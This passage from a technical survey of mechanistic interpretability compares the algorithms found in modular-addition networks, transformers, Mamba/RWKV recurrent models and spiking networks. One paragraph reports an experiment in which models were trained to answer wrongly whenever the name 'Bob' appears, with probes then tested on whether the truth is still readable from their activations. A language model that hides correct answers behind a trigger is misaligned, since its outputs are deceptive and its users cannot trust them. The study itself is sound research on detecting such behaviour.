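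Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock representation does not arise in practice. With $\theta_a = wa$ and $\theta_b = wb$, a first-layer neuron receives $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where training sets the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$. If both phases equal $\phi$, this becomes

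$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

If a neuron has the same phase for both inputs, it responds only to the sum of their embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm, and the possible sums fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons together preserve both inputs' angles, and the possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Across hundreds of networks, the two phases were mostly close to equal in transformers with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation among neurons of one frequency. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead of a disc. The researchers count all these networks as one family because adding the two embeddings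 turns the torus into the disc.

Their evidence that the first layers receive similar inputs is strong, but the networks could still differ later in the computation. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation formula explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP's neurons after the ReLU. In a pure pizza circuit, the extra factor would limit this to $8/\pi^2$, or about 81 percent. Their network may therefore start from a disc and remove most of the dependence on $a - b$ within the MLP. This would reconcile much of the evidence, but it would mean that the clock and pizza networks process similar inputs differently.

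### Recurrent networks and other variations

Several groups have found waves in other networks trained on related tasks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network that uses an algorithm like the one Nanda and colleagues found, and reports that interventions on the weights confirm the network needs these wave frequencies for high accuracy. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers.

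*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers whose weights can take only two or three values tend to learn algorithms similar to those of standard transformers, but that extra noise made them harder to interpret with the same techniques.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is more contested outside addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team later studied networks trained on such reorderings under identical conditions and explained their circuits differently.

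The evidence for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, is much weaker. In an informal project of about 20 hours, one researcher trained a heavily simplified version to predict whether the sum of two numbers was divisible by a large prime, which is easier than predicting the remainder. As the network grokked, the activations of the gates that control how much past information it keeps became more synchronised.

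The researcher found no algorithm in these gates. Their activity seemed to differ between odd and even sums, but a sum equal to a large prime is always odd, so the difference may partly reflect the correct answer. The project shows that grokking can occur outside transformers, but the researcher did not test whether Mamba uses rotation.

### Many explanations for one network

Researchers who disagree about how networks perform modular addition assume that each network has one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (true if exactly one input is true).

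In a circuit-first search, researchers ran every subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each.

In their algorithm-first search, the researchers started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the formula and the corresponding activations in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

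A neuron can have several valid labels because it outputs a number, and an analyst has to decide which values count as "on". Suppose one neuron computes ReLU($A - B + 1$), which is 2 if only $A$ is true, 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 if only $B$ is true. A second neuron does the same with the inputs swapped. If only a 2 counts as on, the neurons mean "only $A$" and "only $B$", and XOR is the OR of the two. If a 1 also counts, they mean "not (only $B$)" and "not (only $A$)", and XOR is the NOT-AND of the two, so the same neurons fit two different algorithms.

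Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits.

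Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour, so having several is not a problem. For people who want a single explanation, they suggest requiring it to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

Accounting for the missing parts would probably reduce the circuit-first counts, because a subnetwork that computes XOR in isolation might contribute little when the whole network runs. The same doubt applied to the pruned circuits from AlexNet. It does not apply to the 159 algorithm-first matches, which come from interventions on the full network. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few observations that could rule out an explanation, and the counts do not carry over directly to networks with richer behaviour.

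### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two networks share an interpretation. The test does not require anyone to write the interpretation down. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their procedure makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn each set of representations into the other. The score, called congruity, is

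$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $s$ counts how often a network is at least as close to its own variant. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each network. If a network's own variant is closer in 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1. If it is closer in 100, the variants are no closer than the other network and the score is 1.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They trained 100 transformers to follow each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks that followed different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted.

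They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models.

The test saves analysts from describing an algorithm, but they still have to find each network's circuit to know which components they can safely change. If they misidentify the circuit's components, the variants may no longer share its interpretation. Sun and Toneva's experiments compare only transformers.

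### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If a small and a large model share an algorithm, a circuit from the small one should help researchers find its counterpart in the large one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this within two families of language models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. Their six tasks covered completing a sentence with the right name, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction and two sets of exam questions.

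The method starts with a list $s_S$ of how much each attention head and MLP layer matters in the small model. A matrix $W$ converts it into scores for the large model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns these into numbers between 0 and 1:

$$m = \sigma(s_S W)$$

The researchers run the large model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then mix the activations of each component $j$:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

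Training adjusts $W$ so that the mixture restores the original output while keeping as few components as possible. The evaluation keeps different proportions of the highest-scoring components and averages how much of the model's behaviour returns.

Shao and colleagues used component scores from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict circuits in the 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks left out of training, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random matrices. Shuffling the small model's component scores made the predictions worse, so the method was using information about which of that model's components mattered.

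The results for larger models were weaker. On multiple-choice questions, the best predicted circuit scored 0.48 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly above the direct method's 0.47. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.51, but the direct method scored 1.02. In the Qwen family, predicted circuits scored only 28 to 33 percent of what the direct method did. Shao and colleagues suggest that small models may provide cleaner signals because the direct method works less well in larger ones. On this task, though, the direct method did much better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one.

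This kind of transfer is between transformers of different sizes. It predicts only which components matter, not what they compute. A correct prediction could therefore help an analyst find a circuit faster, but the analyst would still have to work out the circuit's algorithm.

### Levels of description

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Whether two implementations count as the same depends on what someone needs to know. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need, so rotation and pizza are the same for that purpose. To predict which sums the network will get wrong after all but one circle is removed, however, an analyst must know which of the two it uses.

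Even a formal test depends on a chosen level of description. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the two in one family. But no linear map can recover the torus from the disc, because adding the embeddings discards information. Sun and Toneva's measure requires maps in both directions, so it would probably treat the two representations as different.

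## Recurrent language models: Mamba and RWKV

Most comparisons on modular addition involve small networks trained on a single task. Mamba and RWKV allow a broader test because they are general language models without standard attention. Both are recurrent, meaning they read text one token at a time and carry information forward in a state of fixed size. Mamba appeared in 2023, after most of the techniques that researchers have since tried on it.

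### How a state replaces attention

Mamba's layers read from a residual stream and add to it, as a transformer's do, but a single kind of block replaces both attention and MLP layers. Each block splits its input into many channels. Within a channel, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few before it, and a state-space model (SSM) carries information over longer distances. A gate then multiplies the result.

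For one channel with input $x_t$ at token $t$, the SSM computes

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = c_t \cdot h_t + d\,x_t$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The vector $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $b_t$ how the input enters the state, and $c_t$ how the layer reads the state. The constant $d$ lets some of the input bypass the state. In Mamba, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ depend on the layer's input at that token, which is why its SSM is called selective. A step size $\Delta_t$ links forgetting to writing:

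$$a_t = e^{-\Delta_t \lambda} \qquad\qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

Here $\lambda$ contains learned positive rates, and $B_t$ and $c_t$ are linear functions of all the channels at token $t$. A large step erases much of the state and gives the new input a large weight, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged.

In a toy channel, the state is a single number, $\lambda$, $B_t$ and $c_t$ are all 1, and $d$ is 0. The text is "Mary and John":

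| Token | Input $x$ | Step $\Delta$ | Kept $a$ | Written $b$ | State $h$ | Weight in final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| and | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| John | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.70 |

The state after "and" is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, and after "John" it is 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.6. The last column comes from substituting each step into the next, which turns the recurrence into a weighted sum over past tokens:

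$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, x_j \qquad\qquad \alpha_{tj} = c_t \cdot \left(a_{j+1} \odot \dots \odot a_t \odot b_j\right)$$

(The constant $d$ adds a little to the current token's weight.) "Mary" starts with a weight of 1, which shrinks twice, to 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The weighted sum, 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.7 × 1, is again 2.6.

The formula resembles attention, but the layer has no access to the earlier tokens. With the same steps, inputs of 3 and 11 for the first two tokens would also have given a state of 3.8, and nothing later in this channel could tell the two pairs of inputs apart. The weights of "Mary" and "and" stay in the ratio 9 to 1 from then on, because every later step shrinks both by the same factor. An attention head, by contrast, could ignore "Mary" at one later position and attend to it at the next.

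A state with more numbers is less restrictive. If nothing decays, $\alpha_{tj}$ is the dot product of $c_t$ and $b_j$, so $c_t$ acts like a query and $b_j$ like a key. A channel can then keep up to $N$ inputs fully separate, but additional inputs start to overlap with them.

A circuit contains no loops, and a recurrent model's graph can follow this rule if the analyst treats the state at each token as a separate node, since each state affects only later ones. But a change to one state affects all the states that follow it in that layer, so the graph has long chains that a transformer's graph lacks.

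### Implicit attention

Researchers have many tools for studying a transformer's attention weights. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, made some of these tools usable on recurrent models by writing a whole Mamba layer as a table of weights between tokens. An earlier version, by the same three researchers, covered only the SSM. The new one multiplies four matrices for each channel:

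$$H = W'\,\hat{\alpha}\,Z\,M$$

$M$ contains the convolution's weights, and $\hat{\alpha}$ contains the SSM's weights $\alpha_{tj}$. $Z$ and $W'$ are diagonal matrices for the activation function and the gate, respectively. The activation function can be written as a diagonal matrix because SiLU($x$) equals $x$ times a number between 0 and 1, which goes on the diagonal of $Z$.

The convolution can move a token to a later position before the SSM receives it. Suppose the toy channel's convolution passes on only the previous token. "Mary" then enters the state at the position of "and", and "and" enters at the position of "John". Someone reading only the SSM weights would attribute the 0.70 to "John", although the information came from "and".

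Wolf and colleagues tested their tables mainly on vision versions of Mamba, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. They used each table to rank the pixels by relevance, masked 10 to 90 percent of them, and measured average accuracy. When the most relevant pixels are masked first, a good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. Average accuracy was 11.4 percent with their best method, 16.6 percent with the SSM-only tables, and 15.4 percent with a comparable method on a vision transformer. With the least relevant pixels masked first, where higher accuracy is better, the averages were 51.3, 39.6 and 48.1 percent, respectively.

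The researchers also used the tables to separate objects from their backgrounds. The full version classified 79.6 percent of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent without the gate and 70.0 percent without the convolution, but barely changed without the activation function. On language versions of Mamba, the full version improved on the SSM-only tables by about 2 percent in one masking test and at least 10 percent in another.

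These tests measure whether a table identifies the inputs that affect the output. They don't show what the layer computes from those inputs or why it assigns them those weights. Attention maps have the same limitation. Each channel also has its own table, so there are far more tables to analyze than there are heads in a transformer.

The formulation could still be useful for circuit analysis. Attribution graphs require the connections between positions to be linear, which Ameisen and colleagues achieved in transformers by holding attention fixed. In Mamba, an analyst could record the matrix $H$ for a prompt and hold it fixed. Like the transformer graphs, the resulting graph would not explain where the weights between positions came from.

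### Steering, lenses and probes

Several other tools need only the residual stream. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV with little or no adaptation.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To find the vector for a behaviour $z$, such as refusing requests, the researchers collected multiple-choice questions and recorded the residual stream $r$ at the answer letter. They then subtracted the average for answers that did not show the behaviour from the average for answers that did:

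$$v = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{not } z]$$

While the model ran, they added $v$ multiplied by a number usually between −3 and 3. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size, after training both on the same chat data. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. For some behaviours, including sycophancy, it had almost no effect on either model. In a larger pair of models, RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some of the vectors, but more consistently from layer to layer.

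Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all their information about earlier text passes through a compact state, but the results do not support this. All the figures come from the most responsive layer for each behaviour and steering strength, so they overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

The tuned lens shows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Its predecessor, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and adds a constant, both trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

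Mamba differed in the early layers, where the lens mostly returned the input token. The Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a residual stream that has barely changed since the embedding decodes back to the input token. This design choice is unrelated to recurrence.

Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers trained models to answer incorrectly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained each probe to recognise correct answers on easy questions with "Alice" and tested it on hard questions with "Bob". The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

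| Probe or training method | Mamba | Transformer (BTLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Mamba's activations therefore still contained information about the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. A related test used the probes' outputs to detect whether a prompt came from the "Bob" group. The transformer scored slightly higher on this test, at 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba.

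These three methods work on recurrent models because they need only the vectors each layer produces, regardless of how the layer moves information between tokens. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit-based methods, which do depend on how a layer moves that information.

### Steering through the state

The researchers did adapt one method to the recurrence. They calculated a steering vector from the model's states instead of its residual stream, and added it to the state. In RWKV, adding the vector once, just before the response, affected a whole passage. For example, they subtracted the state for a prompt that asked for English from the state for one that asked for French. After they added half this difference, the model answered "Tell me a story about dogs" in French.

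Adding a steering vector to the state once can have a lasting effect because the recurrence carries it forward. In the toy channel, adding 1 to the state after "Mary" raises the state after "John" by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In a transformer, experimenters typically add the steering vector at every token.

Steering both the state and the residual stream generally had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because steering the residual stream already changes the state, which takes its input from the residual stream.

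### Matching features between architectures

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also need only activation vectors. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used them in *Towards Universality* to test whether Mamba and a transformer represent the same features. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer of both models.

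They then ran a million tokens of text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they calculated its correlation with all 590,000 or so Mamba features and kept the highest value. Taking the best of so many candidates would give fairly high values even by chance, so they also measured a baseline with random features and two upper reference points:

| Features compared with Pythia's | Average highest correlation |
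|---|---|
| Random features of equal number and sparsity | Below about 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.68 |
| Pythia retrained from a different random start | 0.73 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the similarity between matched features only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. For more than 60 percent of the features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the retrained Pythia. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.29. Features also tended to appear at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia usually had its match near layer 10 of Mamba.

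The result held for models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the average was 0.79. It was weaker between Pythia and RWKV, where the average was 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

The averages overstate how much of the models' more complex computation is shared. The features that matched almost perfectly mostly respond to a single token, such as a particular punctuation mark, and a model of any architecture will have such features if it registers its input. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity, the features it rated as more complex matched less well. The ratings are rough, since they explained only 29 percent of the variation in human experts' scores for the same features.

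A low correlation doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the other model. Two features can have the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. In one pair with a correlation of 0.36, the Pythia feature responded to particular kinds of intellectual works, while the Mamba feature responded to long words related to books, videos and events. Because of this ambiguity, the researchers could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

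### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Different circuits could still produce similar features, so the harder test is to trace how both architectures perform the same task. Researchers have often used indirect object identification, the task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia. In this task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

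Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2023. It consists of 26 attention heads, and its main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Certain heads do this by attending directly to the first "John", and others use an induction mechanism.
2. At the final word "to", a second group of heads attends to the second "John" and picks up the information that this name is a repeat.
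3. This information changes the queries of a third group, the name movers. They would otherwise attend to either name, but now they avoid "John", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The circuit also contains heads that counteract the name movers and backup heads that take over if researchers ablate the name movers. Every step relies on a head that attends to a particular earlier word, which Mamba cannot do.

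### The same task in Mamba

In 2024, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau used patching to locate facts stored in Mamba. They edited these facts with ROME, a method developed for transformers that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the name circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They used three names in each prompt because they found that two made the task too simple and the results misleading. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and ends just before the name of the person who received a necklace from Lauren and Isaac, which is "Lucas". The model answered about 96 percent of such prompts correctly.

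They patched in activations from a corrupted prompt, in which a different name changed the answer. Copying the input of layer 0 or layer 39 changed the output most. Setting a layer's output to zero also had the largest effect at these two layers, although the model could lose about half its other layers with little effect on accuracy.

A layer can matter because it moves information between tokens or because it processes each token separately. To distinguish these roles, the researchers replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from the corrupted run. The SSM takes its input from the convolution, so this stopped both from moving information specific to the original prompt between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of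 restored layers, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82 percent of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

The researchers patched each part of layer 39's convolution separately. The convolution passes a name to the next position, where it enters the state. In the example, "Isaac" enters at the comma, "Lucas" at "and", and "Lauren" at "went".

They could also change which name the state contained. For each name $n$ and each of the five places $p$ where a name can appear, they averaged the SSM's input one position after the name to get a vector $\mu_{n,p}$. To replace John with Mary, they changed the input $x$ to

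$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{John},p} + \mu_{\text{Mary},p}$$

This made the model prefer the answer that fitted the new name more than 95 percent of the time. Layer 39 therefore seems to represent names as directions that experimenters can add and subtract, like the features in a transformer's residual stream.

Averages from the first three places were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, worked much worse in the first three. The convolution can't explain this difference, because it reaches back only two tokens in this model and the two tokens before the fifth name are similar to those before the third. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeated names. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, but the researchers left its role for future work.

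To map the whole circuit, they used edge attribution patching. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can patch the connection from layer $i$ to layer $j$ by replacing layer $i$'s output $o_i$ with the corrupted $o_i'$ in layer $j$'s input only. Doing this separately for every connection and token would take about 24,500 runs for a 20-token prompt. The method instead estimates all the effects on the output score $m$ from gradients:

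$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} \approx (o_i' - o_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_j}$$

For example, if a connection's value would fall by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. The researchers averaged the gradient over several partly patched runs to make the estimate more accurate, then kept the smallest set of connections that gave at least 85 percent accuracy. After further pruning inside the layers, the circuit answered 88 percent of new prompts correctly.

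Layer 39 sends its useful output almost entirely to the final token, where the model predicts the name. When the researchers cut all its other outgoing connections in the circuit, accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

The Mamba circuit is much less complete than the one for GPT-2. It shows where names enter the state and where the answer leaves it, but not how the model rules out the repeated names, which is the central step of the task. It is also less tidy, with direct connections from the names to almost every layer up to layer 40. Both models mark repeated names before a later component delivers the answer, so their methods may be broadly similar, but the evidence does not show whether they use the same algorithm.

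### Induction and the off-by-one motif

The comparison is closer for induction. In a transformer, a previous-token head and an induction head work together to continue the sequence A B … A with B. Wang and colleagues traced the equivalent mechanism in Mamba-130M using path patching, which changes an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen paths.

They worked backwards from the output, using random sequences with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart. First, they replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a run in which a different token followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The next largest effect, in layer 20, was between 0.7 and 2.

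They then patched the input to layer 17's SSM one position at a time. Patching it at B had almost no effect, but patching it one position later lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Patching the convolution's inputs showed that both A and B contribute to what enters the state at this later position.

A toy layer shows how this could work on the text A B C A. Suppose the state is a table with a row for each token that could be the answer and a column for each token that could come before it. At every position, the convolution provides the current token and the two before it. The layer writes a 1 in the row of the previous token and the column of the token before that, then reads the column of the current token:

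| Position | Writes to | Reads column |
|---|---|---|
| C | Row B, column A | C (empty) |
| A | Row C, column B | A (contains B) |

At the final A, the layer retrieves B. In Mamba's equations, the channels would be the rows of the state, $b_t$ would select the column to write to, and $c_t$ would select the column to read. The patching results establish where A and B enter the state, but not that the channels, $b_t$ and $c_t$ have exactly these roles.

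Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures use the same induction algorithm, since both store B together with the token before it, A, and retrieve B when A appears again. Mamba implements this algorithm with a convolution and a state in one layer, while the transformer uses two attention heads in separate layers. The researchers acknowledge that they compared the circuits qualitatively, without a measure of similarity.

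They named the delay the off-by-one motif because a token's information enters the state one position late. They saw it again when Mamba-130M identified indirect objects, which agrees with Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's findings in the larger model. For multi-token names, the larger model showed the delay after the first token.

Neither group knows why the delay occurs. Induction does not require it, since the convolution at B's position already has access to both A and B. Because of the delay, an experimenter who applied a transformer method to Mamba unchanged, patching the SSM's input only at B, where a transformer's induction head would attend, would wrongly conclude that layer 17 plays no part.

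### RWKV, Griffin and hybrid models

Circuit tracing in recurrent models has concentrated on Mamba, and other designs may need different adjustments. In the version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues analysed, the state of each channel amounts to a weighted average of past inputs. Before normalisation, an earlier token $j$ has the weight

$$e^{\,k_j - (t-1-j)\,w}$$

where $k_j$ depends on the text around token $j$ and $w$ is a learned rate of decay. With $w = 0.7$, the weight roughly halves with each additional token of distance. The weights are positive and add up to 1, as in attention, whereas Mamba's can be negative. But the current token has no influence on how the average divides its weight among the earlier tokens. It can only change its own share and, through a gate, how much of each channel's average passes through. The toy induction layer, which uses the current token to select a column,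 would therefore not work in this version of RWKV. Its successor, version 5, replaced the state vector with a matrix.

Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind, uses a recurrence close to Mamba's:

$$h_t = a_t\, h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\; i_t\, x_t$$

In Griffin, the gate $i_t$ controls how much of the input enters. If the layer keeps 0.8 of its state, it multiplies the gated input by 0.6. Mamba-2 divides the channels into heads and adds a normalisation step, which adds one matrix to the implicit-attention formula. The derivation for Mamba applies to both models with small changes. Both also have a convolution that could shift tokens.

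Hybrid models such as Griffin and Jamba combine recurrent layers with attention. An analyst could describe both kinds of layer as tables of weights between tokens. Tracing a circuit might still be harder than in either architecture alone, because a name could reach the final token through a recurrent state, attention or both. Blocking one route might have little effect if the other carried the same information. Paulo and colleagues excluded a hybrid called StripedHyena because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network.

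As of 2026, Barez and colleagues still list basic questions about the state as open, including how it stores and updates information, how to trace causes from one update to the next, and whether it exhibits superposition. Superposition is likely because a long text contains far more information than a fixed list of numbers can hold in separate directions. If states do exhibit it, reading them would require a sparse autoencoder (SAE) designed for states, because the SAEs that matched features between Pythia and Mamba worked only on the residual stream.

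## Spiking neural networks

The units of a spiking neural network imitate biological neurons. Each unit carries information forward in a state, as a Mamba layer does, but at each time step it passes on only a spike or nothing, rather than numbers that can take any value. The main practical attraction of these networks is that specialised chips can run them on very little energy when spikes are rare.

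### Leak, threshold and reset

A common type of unit, called leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up its input in a number called the membrane potential. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a version that, for a unit with one input, amounts to

$$U(t) = \beta\, U(t-1) + w\, s(t)$$

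Here $U(t)$ is the potential at step $t$, and $s(t)$ is 1 if an input spike arrives and 0 if not. $w$ is the weight of the connection, and the leak factor $\beta$ sets how much of the old potential remains. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the unit sends a spike and its potential returns to zero.

Suppose that the leak factor is 0.5, the weight 0.7 and the threshold 1. The unit receives two spikes, either in successive steps or three steps apart:

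| Step | Successive spikes | Potential | Spikes three steps apart | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spike | 0.7 | spike | 0.7 |
| 2 | spike | 1.05 (fires) | – | 0.35 |
| 3 | – | 0 | – | 0.175 |
| 4 | – | 0 | spike | 0.7875 |

The unit fires in the first case but not in the second, although the input has the same average activity in both, two spikes in four steps. In a rate code, the number of spikes carries the information, while in a timing code it also matters when they occur. This unit responds to a timing code, so describing its input only by average activity would miss what it computes.

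### Where to read the activation

Circuit analysis needs a number at a specific place in the network. For a spiking unit, that number could be the spike at each step, the potential, the total spike count over a run, or the average rate, but none of these describes the unit completely. For example, units with potentials of 0.9 and 0.1 are both silent, but the next input spike will make only the first one fire.

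The effect of one unit's spike on another also depends on both the connection's weight and how long ago the spike arrived. Until the receiving unit fires, a spike that arrived $k$ steps ago contributes $w\beta^k$ to its potential. In the example, the contributions for delays of zero to three steps are 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875. An analyst could read this list much like a row of weights in a convolution, with delays in place of positions in the image. But when the unit fires, the reset erases the contributions of all earlier spikes, so the list applies only between one output spike and the next.

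Because spikes are all or nothing, a spiking unit is sometimes easier to describe than an ordinary neuron. An exact logical formula describes the example unit, which fires if and only if it receives a spike now, received one in the previous step, and did not fire in that step. (Without a spike in the previous step, older spikes can add at most 0.25 to the new spike's 0.7, which is too little to make the unit fire.)

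Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, turn whole networks into logical formulas that describe how each unit's firing depends on the firing of others over time. As in Mamba, treating each time step separately avoids loops. A logic solver then looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other pixels are. No pixel can be dropped from this set without losing the guarantee, so the set contains no irrelevant pixels. SHAP, a popular method for scoring the importance of inputs, does not guarantee that irrelevant pixels are excluded.

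The networks are very small. They recognise handwritten digits, have one hidden layer of at most 128 units, and restrict their weights to either −1, 0 and 1 or just 0 and 1. The largest was 92 percent accurate on all ten digits. Kar and colleagues also left out the leak, which makes the translation easier, and avoided timing codes because these need more time steps, each of which makes the search harder. The explanations therefore come from networks in which timing matters less than it might with a leak and timing codes.

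### Moving and removing spikes

Ablation can give odd results when a unit has a reset. Suppose the example unit receives spikes at steps 1, 2 and 3. It fires at step 2, resets, and ends with a potential of 0.7. If an experimenter deletes the first input spike, the unit fires at step 3 instead. Comparing spike counts would show no effect because the unit still fires once, but the later spike may affect the next layer differently.

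Replacing a unit's activity with its average causes a different problem. If a unit spikes in 20 percent of steps, its average is 0.2, a value it never sends. Feeding 0.2 into the example unit at every step raises its potential to no more than 0.28, so it never fires. Real spikes with the same average would make it fire whenever two arrived in a row. An experimenter can insert real spikes at the same rate instead, but must choose when they occur, and that choice can determine the result.

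Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, measured how much such small shifts affect a trained network. The network has about 3.3 million parameters and sorts recordings into 35 spoken commands. Its input is a table of spike counts from a model of the inner ear, divided into 140 frequency groups and 5-millisecond steps. For 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every way of moving one count to a neighbouring step in the same frequency group, which made 725,070 altered inputs with unchanged totals.

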